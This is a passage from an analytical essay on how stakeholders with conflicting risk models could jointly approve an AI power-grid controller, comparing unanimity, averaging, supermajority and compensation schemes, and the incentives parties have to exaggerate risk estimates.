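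These certificates cover several goals in one known MDP. With several models, the developer must prove a lower bound on the average risk for a controller that doesn't know which model is true, which is much harder. An approximate bound is enough if it is above the limit.

### Which parties conflict

The three parties can't all agree, but any two of them can:

| Parties who approve | Policy | Risk in both their models | Risk in the third party's model |
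|---|---|---|---|
| Operator and regulator | P, Q and N, one third each | 1.0% | 1.23% (residents) |
| Operator and residents | 20% P, 80% N | 1.0% | 1.28% (regulator) |
| Regulator and residents | 20% Q, 80% N | 1.0% | 1.28% (operator) |

The deadlock therefore comes from all three parties together, not from a conflict between the operator and the regulator. The three form a *minimal conflicting set*, meaning they have no admissible policy but would have one if any party left. The corresponding term is *irreducible infeasible subsystem* in optimisation and *minimal unsatisfiable subset*, a kind of unsatisfiable core, in logic.

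A developer can find such a set by starting with all the parties and removing them one at a time, putting a party back if its removal makes agreement possible. With ten parties, this takes ten searches for a policy. The resulting set is minimal, meaning that removing any party from it would make agreement possible, but a smaller conflicting set may exist. *Irreducible infeasible subsystems of semidefinite systems* (Kellner, Pfetsch and Theobald, 2018) notes that finding the smallest is NP-hard even for linear inequalities.

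Positive weights don't always identify a minimal conflict either. If each party has one linear condition, a theorem by Gleeson and Ryan says that the minimal conflicts correspond exactly to the corner points of the set of weights that prove infeasibility. Kellner and colleagues show that this can fail when a party has several conditions, as it does under the every-model version of the unanimity rule. Restated for three parties who must choose two numbers x and y, one of their examples is:

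- Party A requires x ≤ 0.
- Party B requires x + y ≥ 1.
- Party C requires both y ≤ x − 1 and x ≥ 2.

A's and C's conditions on x already contradict each other, so the conflict would remain without B. But B's condition and C's condition on y together imply x ≥ 1, which also contradicts A. This second proof is valid and lies at a corner point, yet it gives B a positive weight. A developer who published it would bring B into negotiations where B's concessions couldn't resolve the conflict.

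There may also be several minimal conflicts. Suppose a hospital joins, and the risk in its model is 0.5% under P and Q but 2% under N. The hospital can accept N with a probability of at most one third, so it conflicts directly with the residents. The minimal conflicts are now {operator, regulator, residents} and {hospital, residents}.

To make agreement possible, at least one stakeholder in each conflict has to give way. The groups that achieve this without any unnecessary members are the *minimal correction subsets*, which *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization* (2021) defines for logical formulas. Here they are {residents}, {operator, hospital} and {regulator, hospital}. Overruling the residents would require the fewest stakeholders to give way, because the residents appear in both conflicts, but that doesn't make their model less likely to be true.

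### Raising the limit

The simplest response is for all parties to raise the limit by the same amount, the smallest that lets a policy pass in every model. Without the hospital, the new limit is 1.0875%, and the only mixture that meets it selects N with probability 62.5% and P and Q with 18.75% each. If the risk is spread evenly across the year, the parties could get roughly the same result from a sixteen-week cycle with ten weeks of N, three of P and three of Q.

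Each party would then accept less than one extra major blackout per thousand years, compared with the old limit. That seems a small concession, but this only works if the parties are free to change the limit and 1% was a rough figure in the first place. A developer who expects the limit to rise whenever no policy passes also has less reason to look for a safer one.

Wu and Lyu minimise the total overrun instead. They write the rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on measured quantities over time, and divide them into negotiable and non-negotiable rules. Each negotiable rule φ gets an allowance δ_φ ≥ 0, and the controller finds the driving plan with the smallest sum of allowances.

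For the grid, this method selects P, Q and N with a probability of one third each. The total overrun is 0.23 points, compared with 3 × 0.0875 = 0.26 points when everyone's limit rises equally. But the total doesn't reflect how the overrun is divided. The residents bear all of it, and the operator and the regulator concede nothing.

Sometimes several policies tie for the smallest total overrun. If only the operator and the regulator had to approve, with a limit of 0.8%, any mixture of P and Q that selected P between 43% and 57% of the time would have a total overrun of 0.2 points. At one end of that range, the overrun would be entirely in the operator's model, and at the other end, entirely in the regulator's.

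Several plans can tie for the smallest total, so Wu and Lyu add a second stage that compares the consequences of plans at or near that total. In the driving case, it estimates the risk to each road user as the probability of a collision times its severity times the person's vulnerability. It then keeps the plans in which no objective could improve without making another worse. This works for a car because the car uses one set of predictions to compare all the plans. The operator and the regulator would predict different consequences for the same plan, so the disagreement that blocked approval would come back in the second stage.

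### Choosing whose limit gives way

The parties could keep the 1% limit and satisfy as many people as possible. In logic, this is the *MaxSAT* problem. For linear inequalities, *A Branch and Cut Algorithm for the Halfspace Depth Problem* (2009) explains that this means dropping the smallest set of conditions that includes at least one from every minimal conflict.

With three parties, a policy can pass in at most two models, and all three pairs in the table achieve this. The parties therefore need another rule to break the tie. They might choose the pair that leaves the third party with the smallest overrun, which again means overruling the residents, at 1.23%. Counting also ignores the size of a breach, so a policy that one party puts at 1.01% counts the same as one it puts at 10%.

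Ranking the specifications would avoid ties. The developer satisfies the highest-ranked limit, then each lower one as far as possible. If the order is operator, regulator, residents, the result is one third each of P, Q and N. If the residents come first and the operator second, the result is 20% P and 80% N, and the regulator is left with 1.28%.

Rankings make sense when the requirements differ in importance. Most people, for example, would put avoiding a pedestrian above staying behind a painted line. Even then, Wu and Lyu object that a fixed order rules out trade-offs that depend on the situation. The problem is more basic for the grid, because all three parties have the same specification. Ranking the specifications would mean ranking the parties, or how much their models deserve to be believed, and the parties would have to agree on that ranking before they knew whose model was right.

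### Settling the fact in dispute

Gathering evidence about the disputed facts is the only response so far that doesn't require anyone to accept more risk or give up a say, but the parties need to know which facts affect whether they can agree. More data on the cable and the batteries might settle the operator and regulator's argument, but they already have a mixture they can both accept. If the residents' estimate for AI control fell from 1.4% to 1.05%, all three could approve a mixture of one third each. Faults in a controller are also easier to study than major blackouts, since engineers can test the controller on a simulated grid thousands of times.

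The evidence doesn't have to be conclusive. Suppose a study will name one of the three models as the true one, and that it is right 80% of the time and otherwise equally likely to name either of the other two. The grid then runs under P, Q or N according to whether the study names the operator's, the regulator's or the residents' model. In the operator's model the risk is

0.8 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 1.6% + 0.1 × 1.2% = 0.44%,

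and in the regulator's model it is the same. In the residents' model it is

0.8 × 0.9% + 0.2 × 1.4% = 1.0%.

The plan passes in all three models and leaves time for the study. If people run the grid by hand for the first six months while the engineers work, and the risk is spread evenly across the year, the total risk is 0.82% in the operator's and regulator's models and 0.95% in the residents'.

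For this to work, the parties must agree on how reliable the study is, although they disagree about what the result will be. They must also commit to the result, as they did with the coin. If the result favors the operator's model, the residents must accept P, which they put at 1.4% unless the study has changed their estimate.

Evidence can also show that there is no solution. The delivery robot that Andriushchenko and colleagues describe can see where the obstacles are before it sets off, but if a chair stands near the entrance, no route gives it the required 99% chance of reaching the desk. The grid doesn't have this problem, because each party's model has at least one policy that passes.

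### Falling back on a default

The parties could agree in advance on what happens if they can't approve any policy. Engineers often build such a default into a control system. Dalrymple mentions one such design as an option for the ARIA programme. Before every action, the verifier must certify that a backup controller could still very likely return the system to a safe state afterwards. If the certificate fails or arrives too late, the backup takes over.

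The backup in this design has to be verifiably safe, but it needn't do anything else well. Parking a car or shutting down a chemical plant may qualify, although the ambulance example shows that even stopping isn't always safe. The grid has no such backup, because manual operation is itself over the limit.

A default of manual operation (N) favours the residents, as Bewley's inertia does. They are content with N, so they lose nothing if the talks fail, while the operator and the regulator believe that every year of delay carries a 1.2% risk.

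### Counting only the harm that the AI system adds

Another way to ensure that some policy always passes is to write the default into the specification. Dalrymple's sample specification does this:

the probability that somebody is harmed with the AI controller running, who would not have been harmed if it had done nothing, must be below 10⁻⁴.

Both halves of the condition refer to the same course of events, with the same weather and equipment failures. Ammann still uses a limit on harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual" as an example in the 2026 thesis.

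If the AI system does nothing, it can't cause harm that doing nothing would have avoided. The probability of such harm is therefore exactly zero in every model, however pessimistic. Doing nothing is always an admissible policy, so adding parties can never empty the set of admissible policies.

In the grid example, the harm is a major blackout, and doing nothing means manual operation. The figures in the table give only a range for the result. If the risk is a under an AI policy and b under N, the probability of a blackout that N would have avoided is between a − b (or zero, if that is negative) and a. For P, the range is 0% to 0.2% in the operator's model, 0.4% to 1.6% in the regulator's and 0.5% to 1.4% in the residents'.

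*Counterfactual harm* (2022) uses a medical example to show why overall rates aren't enough. Two treatments have the same recovery rate, but only one kills patients who would have survived untreated. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 50 of 100 patients would die without treatment. Treatment 1 saves 30 of them and harms nobody. Treatment 2 saves 40 but kills 10 who would have lived. Twenty patients die under either treatment.

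This is a real moral difference and a good reason to care about added harm. But added harm gives the parties a new question to disagree about, and the answer is very hard to test. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment, or the same winter on the grid under both P and N. Two parties could agree on the blackout rate under every policy and still disagree about how many of P's blackouts would have happened anyway.

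The limit of 10⁻⁴, or 0.01%, is also far stricter than 1%. In the operator's model, Q alone adds a risk of at least 0.4%, so the coin flip between P and Q adds at least 0.2%. The coin flip therefore fails the limit, even though the operator and the regulator both believe it would reduce the total risk from 1.2% to 0.9%, because blackouts that the AI system prevents don't offset the ones it causes. If the risk is spread evenly across the year, then on the residents' figures the limit would allow AI control for between two and a half and seven days a year, depending on how many of the AI system's blackouts would also have happened under N.

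Dalrymple leaves the comparison of benefits and risks to the sociotechnical gate, where stakeholders would check that the expected benefits exceed the expected risks. But stakeholders with different world models have different expectations, so they may disagree about P at the gate as they did before.

A simpler specification would require only that the total risk in every party's model be no higher than under N. Checking it doesn't require guessing what would have happened in a particular winter, and N always passes. For the grid, N is the only policy that passes, because any amount of AI control raises the risk in the residents' model. The rule would approve manual operation even though the operator and the regulator think a 1.2% risk is unacceptable, since it only compares policies with N and sets no limit on N's own risk.

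What counts as doing nothing may also change over time. Suppose the AI system has run the grid for ten years and its former human operators have retired. If the system now did nothing, nobody would balance supply and demand, and a major blackout would follow within hours. Almost any blackout the system caused would then have happened anyway, so nearly every policy would pass. To prevent this, the specification would have to define doing nothing as handing over to a trained human crew, and somebody would have to keep paying that crew.

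## How a pessimistic party gains a veto

The parties don't have equal influence under the unanimity rule, because whether a policy passes depends only on the binding model. Any party can block a policy by raising its estimate far enough, which makes its own model the binding one, but lowering its estimate changes nothing unless its model was already binding.

For example, the regulator's estimate of 1.6% rules out P. The operator could cut its own estimate for P from 0.2% to 0.01%, on excellent evidence, and P would still fail. If the operator instead raised its estimate to 1.1%, P would fail even if the regulator came to accept it. In an average of ten equally weighted estimates, by contrast, a change of one percentage point by one party moves the result by a tenth of a point, up or down.

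When the parties can mix policies, the least favourable weights measure each party's influence. When the residents estimated 1.4% for P and Q, their model had a weight of 0.375. If they raised their estimates for P, Q and N by 0.1 points each, the lowest limit that any mixture could meet would rise by 0.375 × 0.1, or about 0.04 points. A party that estimated 0.5% for all three policies would have a weight of zero and could double its estimates without changing that limit.

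### Fear of the AI and fear of the present

The residents fear the AI controller. When they reject P and Q, people keep running the grid by hand, which is what the residents want. The hospital from the previous section fears manual operation. It can reject manual operation, but that doesn't stop anyone from doing it.

If both parties have a veto, no policy passes and N continues by default. The residents put the resulting grid at 0.9%, but the hospital puts it at 2%, twice the limit. Equal vetoes therefore favor whoever prefers the current arrangement. If P had been running for ten years, the hospital's veto would keep the AI system in place and the residents' veto would have no effect.

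### What the residents gain by exaggerating

Suppose the residents' engineers really estimate the risk at 1.05% under P and Q, and still at 0.9% under N. As the previous section noted, all three parties can then approve a mixture of one third each of P, Q and N. No other mixture passes, because the residents need N's share to be at least one third, while the operator and the regulator need it to be at most one third.

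If the residents report 1.4% instead, no policy passes. If the parties have agreed to use the maxmin choice in that case, N's share rises from 33% to 62.5%. On the residents' true estimate, the risk falls to 1.05% − 0.625 × 0.15% = 0.96%. In the operator's and the regulator's models, the risk rises to 1.09%, so the operator and the regulator each lose about twice as much safety as the residents gain.

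If the residents report a risk of x% for P and Q, where x is at least 1.05, the maxmin share of N is (x − 0.9) / (x − 0.6). Larger exaggerations therefore always bring them closer to full manual operation:

| Reported risk of P and Q | Share of N | Risk on the residents' true estimate | Risk in the operator's and regulator's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05% (honest) | 33% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 1.4% | 62.5% | 0.96% | 1.09% |
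| 3% | 87.5% | 0.92% | 1.16% |
| 10% | 97% | 0.90% | 1.19% |

The residents can do even better by also exaggerating the risk of the option they like. If they report 1.4% for P and Q and 1.2% for N, maxmin selects N alone. In general, a party that reports the highest risk for every policy gets its favourite under maxmin, because maxmin then compares the policies using only that party's figures.

Exaggerating helps the party only if it prefers the fallback to the policy that an honest report would produce. If the grid already ran under P and would stay under P if approval failed, exaggerating would leave the residents with 1.05% instead of 1.0%. They would have no reason to exaggerate, and might hide some of their doubts to get the mixture approved.

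The temptation arises because the rule tests whether a policy's risk is within 1%, while the residents care whether the policy is better than the alternative. They expect a risk of 0.9% from manual operation, so a policy with a risk of 1.0% meets the rule but is worse in their view. A vote between two options avoids this mismatch. Nakada and colleagues show that under voting rules that meet their robustness criterion, a voter never does better by voting insincerely. But their voters only state which of two options they prefer, whereas the parties here report risk figures for several policies.

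Parties can also exaggerate to influence which of the passing policies is chosen. With only the operator and the regulator, the coin between P and Q passes if the probability of P is between 43% and 57%. If the operator overstates the risk of Q as 2%, only probabilities between about 56% and 57% still pass, and the risk the operator actually expects falls from 0.9% to about 0.8%. If the regulator also overstates the risk of P in the same way, nothing passes. Both parties then face a 1.2% risk if the fallback is manual operation, but if the fallback is maxmin, the two exaggerations cancel out and the parties get the fair coin.

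A sincere pessimist and a strategic one can submit the same model, and the verifier will then produce the same figures and certificate for both. It checks policies against the submitted models but doesn't check whether those models reflect what their owners believe. An exaggerated model also doesn't need to contain an obvious falsehood. If a blackout requires five things to go wrong in succession, raising each probability by 6% raises the probability of a blackout from 1.05% to 1.4%. Engineers who dislike the AI system could make five such choices without noticing that all of them increase the estimated risk.

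### Protection from other people's decisions

In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed giving everyone a veto over public spending by requiring unanimous consent, so that a measure would pass only if it left nobody worse off. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) built a general theory on this idea. Economists had long studied *external costs*, which are costs that people bear because of others' actions and can neither prevent nor be compensated for. Factory smoke is the standard example. Buchanan and Tullock pointed out that a majority vote imposes the same kind of cost on the minority.

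One of Buchanan and Tullock's examples is an oil field with many owners. Each owner's unrestricted drilling harms the others, so an owner with unusually modern equipment may welcome collective limits. But a majority may set quotas that suit older equipment, and the modern owner would then still bear a cost imposed by others. Only a unanimity rule guarantees that no owner bears such a cost. They conclude that if reaching decisions took no time or effort, a rational person who didn't yet know which side she would be on in future votes would always support the unanimity rule.

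They don't conclude that groups should always require unanimity. Reaching full agreement takes bargaining, which quickly gets harder as the group grows, so people may unanimously agree to make some later decisions by a less demanding rule. Their argument also fits a long series of decisions better than the approval of one AI system, where the residents already know that they will be the ones who object.

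Still, without a veto, residents who sincerely put the risk of P and Q at 1.4% each could not refuse the mixture of one third each. The other two parties could approve it, and the residents would face a risk they estimate at 1.23%.

Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, replies that nobody can have a general right to refuse, because people are always vulnerable to one another's decisions. He cites Dahl and Lindblom's point that government inaction is as much a policy choice as government action. When the residents block the mixture, the operator and the regulator face a risk of 1.2% instead of 1.0%, and they cannot refuse that either. Rae observes that unanimity would let him keep his "twenty-seventh fur coat" when the alternative was to feed somebody's sick child. The economist Murray Rothbard, quoted in the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, similarly called Buchanan and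 Tullock's rule a "fallacious support for the status quo".

The default need not be the status quo. As Rae reads Wicksell, spending needed unanimous consent to continue as well as to increase, so any objector could end an existing programme. That rule works for a budget, since a government can spend nothing on a programme, but it wouldn't work for a grid, which somebody or something has to run every hour.

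Rae accepts that other voting rules share many of unanimity's faults. He also recognises that unanimity is self-enforcing in some groups, such as a cartel or an alliance between equals, because any member who leaves can destroy the benefit for everyone. The operator and the regulator are close to this position, because the operator controls the equipment and the regulator controls the licence. The residents can't stop the project alone, so they have a veto only if somebody grants them one.

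### Jurors who vote against their own evidence

Research on juries has raised a different worry about unanimity, that it may allow the mistakes it is supposed to prevent. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models jurors who all want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Each juror has a private piece of evidence that may be misleading. They vote once, without discussion, and a conviction needs every vote.

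Suppose twelve jurors start with even odds of guilt, each has evidence that is right 80% of the time, and each wants to convict if guilt is more likely than innocence. A juror whose evidence suggests innocence affects the verdict only if the other eleven vote to convict. If those eleven followed their evidence, the odds of guilt would be 4¹¹ to 1, and her evidence would lower them only to 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. She therefore does better to vote to convict. But the other jurors can reason the same way, so their votes are weaker evidence than she assumed.

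In equilibrium, jurors with evidence of innocence still vote to convict with some probability σ, which makes them exactly indifferent between the two votes:

((0.8 + 0.2σ) / (0.2 + 0.8σ))¹¹ = 4.

The numerator is the probability that another juror votes to convict a guilty defendant, and the denominator is the same probability for an innocent one. The 4 on the right is the strength of the juror's own evidence of innocence. The solution is σ ≈ 0.81. An innocent defendant is then convicted with probability (0.2 + 0.8σ)¹², or about 14%, and a guilty one goes free with probability 37%. If seven votes were enough and everybody voted sincerely, these figures would be about 0.4% and 2%. Under unanimity, the probability of convicting an innocent defendant rises towards 16% as the jury grows.

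Approving an AI policy corresponds to convicting a defendant, because both require every vote. The model therefore suggests that requiring unanimity could make dangerous policies *more* likely to be approved.

The result holds under several changes to the model. *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries* (Duggan and Martinelli, 1998) lets the strength of the evidence vary continuously. As the jury grows, the probability of a mistake goes to zero under every rule that requires a fixed fraction of votes, except unanimity. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* (Ryan, 2019) gives all jurors the same set of prior probabilities and has them vote by maxmin. The probability of convicting an innocent defendant still exceeds a fixed positive level, however large the jury.

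But these jurors would agree if they pooled their evidence, so each has good reason to defer to the rest, whereas the operator and the regulator have seen each other's models and still disagree. They also don't cast secret votes, because the verifier computes the result from the models they submit. The jury problem could still arise while the parties are building those models. An engineer who half suspects a fault in the AI controller might leave it out, reasoning that if the fault were real, another party's model would include it. If every party's engineers did this, the policy would pass in all the models, and the veto would not protect anyone from the fault.

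Experiments support the model's account of individual votes better than its prediction about verdicts. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) reports tests with groups of three or six people, who decided by majority or unanimity, with or without discussion. As the model predicts, many participants under unanimity voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own evidence pointed to innocence. Yet the groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to the model's prediction.

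Discussion weakens the problem further. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 1997) adds either mistrials or limited communication to the model and finds general conditions under which jurors vote sincerely. Under those conditions, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule. *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) tested simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity in groups with common interests and groups with conflicting ones. The rules led to very different outcomes without discussion, but discussion reduced the differences and made decisions more efficient under all three rules.

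Unanimity may also encourage people to investigate for longer. *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, by Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, models a committee that can keep collecting information before it votes. In the model, rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions. For the grid, though, longer deliberation also means more months of manual operation.

Discussion helps less when members may have hidden aims. *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) reports a result by Austen-Smith and Feddersen that people are especially unlikely to share private information truthfully if they have vetoes and don't know each other's preferences. Bouton and his co-authors study committees in which some members prefer the status quo whatever the evidence, and nobody else knows who they are.

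They propose giving each member three choices: consent, dissent or veto. A reform passes if enough members consent and nobody vetoes it. Members can then express mild doubts without blocking the reform. In one example, three members who want the right decision each have evidence that is right two thirds of the time. Under ordinary unanimity, their equilibrium decision is right about 65% of the time. With the option to dissent, they can follow the majority of the evidence and are right 74% of the time. The dissent option improves decisions among people who share a goal, but a member who always prefers the status quo still vetoes every reform.

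### Rewarding accurate forecasts

The parties could try to make exaggeration expensive. A *proper scoring rule* pays forecasters, or fines them, in such a way that they expect to do best by reporting what they believe. Under a quadratic rule, a party that reports a probability r of a major blackout pays

K × (r − y)²,

where K is a sum of money and y is 1 if a major blackout happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the party really believes the probability is b, reporting r instead of b raises its expected fine by K × (r − b)².

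For rare events, this penalty is tiny. With K at €1 million, reporting 1.4% instead of 1.05% would cost the residents an expected €12 a year if their forecast were always tested. The actual expected cost is lower, because they pay only if the AI system runs and tests their forecast, which happens 37.5% of the time under the maxmin mixture. If a major blackout would cost them €10 million, the exaggeration is worth about €4,400 a year to them. K would have to be nearly €1 billion for the expected penalty to outweigh that gain. Even then, the residents would still benefit from a smaller exaggeration, because the penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the gain from a small exaggeration is roughly proportional to its size.

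A party that blocks the AI system completely faces no penalty, because nobody finds out how P would have performed. The rule works better for frequent events, such as small faults during a trial, but a party can forecast those honestly and still exaggerate how often a small fault turns into a major blackout.

Insurance has similar limits. Suppose somebody offers the residents cover that costs €12,000 a year and pays €1 million after a major blackout under P. If they really put the risk at 1.4% a year, they should expect to gain €2,000 from buying it, whereas at 1.05% they should expect to lose €1,500. A refusal would therefore cast doubt on the higher figure. But it wouldn't prove dishonesty, since Bewley's cautious investors also refuse bets when they honestly hold a range of probabilities.

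### Buying consent

Buchanan and Tullock expect people to overcome many vetoes with side payments. In their version of the factory example, the neighbours pay a tax that helps the factory's owners buy equipment to reduce smoke. If the smoke does enough damage, some deal of this kind makes everyone better off, so everyone can agree to it.

The residents and the grid operator can still reach a deal even if the residents sincerely put the risk of a blackout at 1.4% under P and Q. In their model, the mixture of one third each has a risk of 1.23%, which is 0.33 points more than N. If a blackout would cost them €10 million, they need at least €33,000 a year in compensation. The operator believes that switching from N to the mixture lowers the risk from 1.2% to 1.0%. If a blackout would cost the operator €100 million, it should be willing to pay up to €200,000 a year. Any payment between these amounts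 leaves both better off by their own estimates.

The payment doesn't change the residents' model, in which the mixture still exceeds the limit, so they would have to accept a higher limit in return for money. That trade is reasonable if the limit reflects how much risk they are willing to take, but not if it protects people who don't share in the payment. A public regulator couldn't accept such a deal, since selling its approval would be corruption.

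Payments also strengthen the motive to exaggerate. If the residents' true estimate is 1.05%, they need only €10,000 in compensation, but a claim of 1.4% makes a demand for €33,000 look modest. With several veto holders, each can hold out for most of the operator's €200,000. Opponents of the project can also pay veto holders to block it. Rae quotes Alexander Hamilton's warning that if peace needed more than a majority, a foreign ally who wanted a war to continue could more easily prevent peace by bribery.

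The parties could instead charge for each veto, which would discourage objections from people with little at stake. But a residents' association may be unable to afford a fee that a power company could easily pay.

### A veto only over harm to oneself

Another safeguard would let each party object only to harm to itself. The residents could then block a policy over blackouts in their own streets, but not over blackouts elsewhere. This would stop parties from using distant harms as a pretext.

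Such a rule would help little with the grid, because a major blackout affects everyone in the region. It would also wrongly remove the veto of the regulator, which suffers almost no harm of its own and whose job is to object on behalf of others. Future residents and people in the neighbouring region would lose protection unless some party could speak for them. As in the example of the two towns, the rule can even allow a policy that each party expects to flood the other.

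The parties would also need to agree on what counts as harm. If lost profit counts, the operator could veto a safer policy because it costs too much. If only injury and damage count, the veto is harder to abuse, but the residents can still exaggerate the probability of damage to their own homes.

### Tests that a model must pass

The remaining safeguard is to keep bad models out of the set. A party's model could count only if it fits the available data well enough, or if independent experts find its assumptions defensible.

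With a *likelihood cut-off*, the parties compare how much probability each model gave to the observed data. They might exclude any model that gave the data less than one twentieth of the probability that the best model did. Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, illustrates why a model's earlier predictions matter. Alice gives a 90% chance to no disease outbreak and 10% to a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe outbreak. They then learn that there is an outbreak, but not whether it is mild or severe. Alice becomes certain that it is mild, while Bob remains certain that it is severe. Their new beliefs alone are no reason to trust one of them more, but Alice had given an outbreak only a 10% chance and Bob had been certain of one. The parties should therefore record their predictions before the data arrive.

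For major blackouts, such a test excludes optimistic models much faster than pessimistic ones. Two major blackouts in two years under P would be 64 times as probable in the regulator's model as in the operator's, which would be enough to exclude the operator's model. Excluding the regulator's model would take about 212 years of P without a major blackout. Blackout data will therefore hardly ever protect the parties from an exaggerated estimate of the risk.

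More frequent events are more informative. Suppose the operator's model predicts four controller faults a month, the residents' model predicts eight, and engineers count twelve in a three-month trial. If faults occur independently, the data favour the operator's model by about 40 to 1, and the residents' model fails the test. But the residents can halve its predicted fault rate, double the probability that a fault causes a blackout, and submit a new model that fits the trial and still puts the risk at 1.4%. To catch this, the test would have to cover each link between a small fault and a major blackout.

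A strict test can also exclude a correct model. If one party's model is exactly right, a given rival has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever looking at least 20 times better. With nine rivals, the chance that at least one does so could be as high as 45%. To keep that chance to at most 5%, the parties would need a cut-off of 1 in 180 instead of 1 in 20, which would also keep more bad models.

Expert auditors can examine assumptions for which there are no data, such as how many batteries would fail together in a severe cold spell. They might also notice that a party had skewed five probabilities in the same direction. But if the auditors disagree among themselves or trained with the operator's engineers, the residents have little reason to accept their decision.

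Whoever runs the test gains much of the power that the veto was supposed to spread among the parties. A developer would be tempted to exclude the models that block its policies. The regulator knows the subject, but it would be judging its own model along with those of its opponents. Somebody would have to appoint an independent panel, and if all the parties must agree on it, a party that expects its model to fail can block the appointment.

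The test therefore replaces one dispute with another, but the new one may be easier to settle. The parties can agree on the data, the cut-off and the auditors before they know whose model will fail, when each still has reason to want a fair test. They also need to decide what happens to a party whose model fails. If it can keep submitting new models, it can adjust them until one passes the test and still blocks the policy. If it loses its say, the group has stopped requiring a stakeholder's consent because of a statistical result. As a compromise, the group could let the party revise its model once and then, on its behalf, use the nearest model that passes. This might work for the residents' fears about controller faults, which engineers can study in a trial. In the disagreement over batteries in a cold spell, there may be too little evidence for any fair test to exclude either side.

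## Rules that ask for less than unanimity

When no policy passes in every model, the parties can keep their models and relax the rule that combines them. Each of the rules below takes some protection away from at least one party. The three-party grid shows how much, and from whom. These are the yearly risks of a major blackout, with the residents' higher estimate for AI control:

| Policy | Operator's model | Regulator's model | Residents' model |
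|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Q | 1.6% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Coin flip between P and Q | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| N | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.9% |

The limit is still 1%, and the unanimity rule approves none of these policies and no mixture of them.

### Averaging the models

The parties could give each model a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and approve a policy if

w₁φ(π, m₁) + … + wₙφ(π, mₙ) ≤ t.

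Statisticians call this *linear pooling*. If the operator and the regulator get equal weights, then by the earlier calculation AI control passes only if the residents' weight is at most 20%, and N passes only if their weight is at least two thirds. With equal weights for all three parties, the residents' weight is one third, so nothing passes.

As in the two-party case, P has the same average as the coin flip, so the parties may end up with P if the residents' weight is 20% or less. The regulator puts P at 1.6% and the residents put it at 1.4%.

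Pooling also leaves a pessimist with a lot of power. With equal weights, the coin flip passes only if the residents estimate its risk at 1.2% or less. Any party with a third of the weight can block any policy by estimating its risk at more than 3%, which is not a high figure for someone who strongly distrusts the AI controller.

One argument for averaging is that it can correct a bias in choosing a policy. A developer who compares thousands of policies tends to pick one whose risk the model underestimates, a bias known as the *optimizer's curse*. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove that averaging each policy's results over the possible models removes this bias on average. In their small test problem, policies optimised for a single estimated model consistently did worse than predicted. But the proof assumes that each model's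 weight is its correct probability given the data. The parties would have to negotiate their weights, so a weight of 20% would not measure how likely the residents are to be right.

### Passing in most of the models

A *supermajority rule* approves a policy if it meets the limit in at least k of the n models. With k = 2, the coin flip passes, because the operator and the regulator both put it at 0.9%. P, Q and N each meet the limit in only one model, so they fail. The residents lose all protection, because the coin flip would still pass if they put it at 40%.

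Researchers who plan with uncertain models have a close relative of this rule. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, propose *percentile criteria* as a compromise between optimistic and pessimistic views of a model's errors. In terms of risk, the planner gives each model a probability, chooses a confidence level α, and scores a policy by

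the lowest y such that P(φ(π, m) ≤ y) ≥ α,

where the probability is over the models. If each party's model has probability 1/3 and α is 2/3, the score is the middle one of the three estimates. That is 0.9% for the coin flip, 1.2% for N and 1.4% for P and Q, and no mixture scores lower than the coin flip. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019), in *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, apply the criterion to a finite list of models, which is the parties' situation, and point out that it becomes the worst-case rule when α is 1.

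They test it on stocks of relief supplies during a slow disaster such as a famine. There, y is naturally read as the budget that covers the expected costs in all but the worst few per cent of cases. If one of those cases occurs, a relief agency can ask for more money. The residents have no such remedy, because the excluded case is the one in which they are right.

Lobo and colleagues object to percentile criteria for this reason, among others. The score doesn't depend on how bad things are in the models beyond the percentile, or on the average. Mixing two approved policies can also produce one that fails. The coin flip passes in two models, and so does the mixture of 20% P and 80% N, which the operator and the residents accept. Choosing between these two policies at random gives risks of 0.95%, 1.09% and 1.2%, so the result passes only in the operator's model.

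Lobo and colleagues prefer a *soft-robust* score, which in terms of risk is

(1 − λ) × (average over all models) + λ × (average over the worst 1 − α of them),

with λ between 0 and 1. With three equally weighted models and α = 2/3, the worst third is simply the worst model. If λ is 1/2, N scores 1.15%, the coin flip 1.23%, and P and Q 1.33%. The coin flip beats N only if λ is below 1/7. Nothing passes at any λ, because the averages alone already exceed 1%.

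They also prove that this score equals the worst case over a restricted set of weightings. In the example, the set contains every weighting that gives each party between 1/6 and 2/3 of the total weight. The soft-robust rule therefore applies the unanimity rule to these weighted averages of the parties' models, but not to the individual models.

Voting theory provides a different argument for majority rule. Nakada and colleagues define a member's *responsiveness* as the probability that the outcome agrees with that member's vote. They call a voting rule robust if, under every probability distribution of votes that the planner considers possible, at least one member's responsiveness exceeds one half. They prove that a rule is robust exactly when there are fixed non-negative weights for which the weighted average of the members' responsiveness exceeds one half under every such distribution.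 If the planner considers every distribution possible, only weighted majority rules without ties are robust.

Unanimity among three parties fails this test. Suppose exactly two of the three approve each new policy, and the objector is equally likely to be any of them. The unanimity rule rejects every policy, so each party gets its way a third of the time. A rule that always did the opposite would give each party its way two thirds of the time. But the unanimity rule passes the test if the planner is sure that a lone objector will appear less than half of the time. Strict supermajority rules have the same weakness as unanimity. If a policy needs six of nine votes and exactly five parties approve, the average responsiveness is 4/9.

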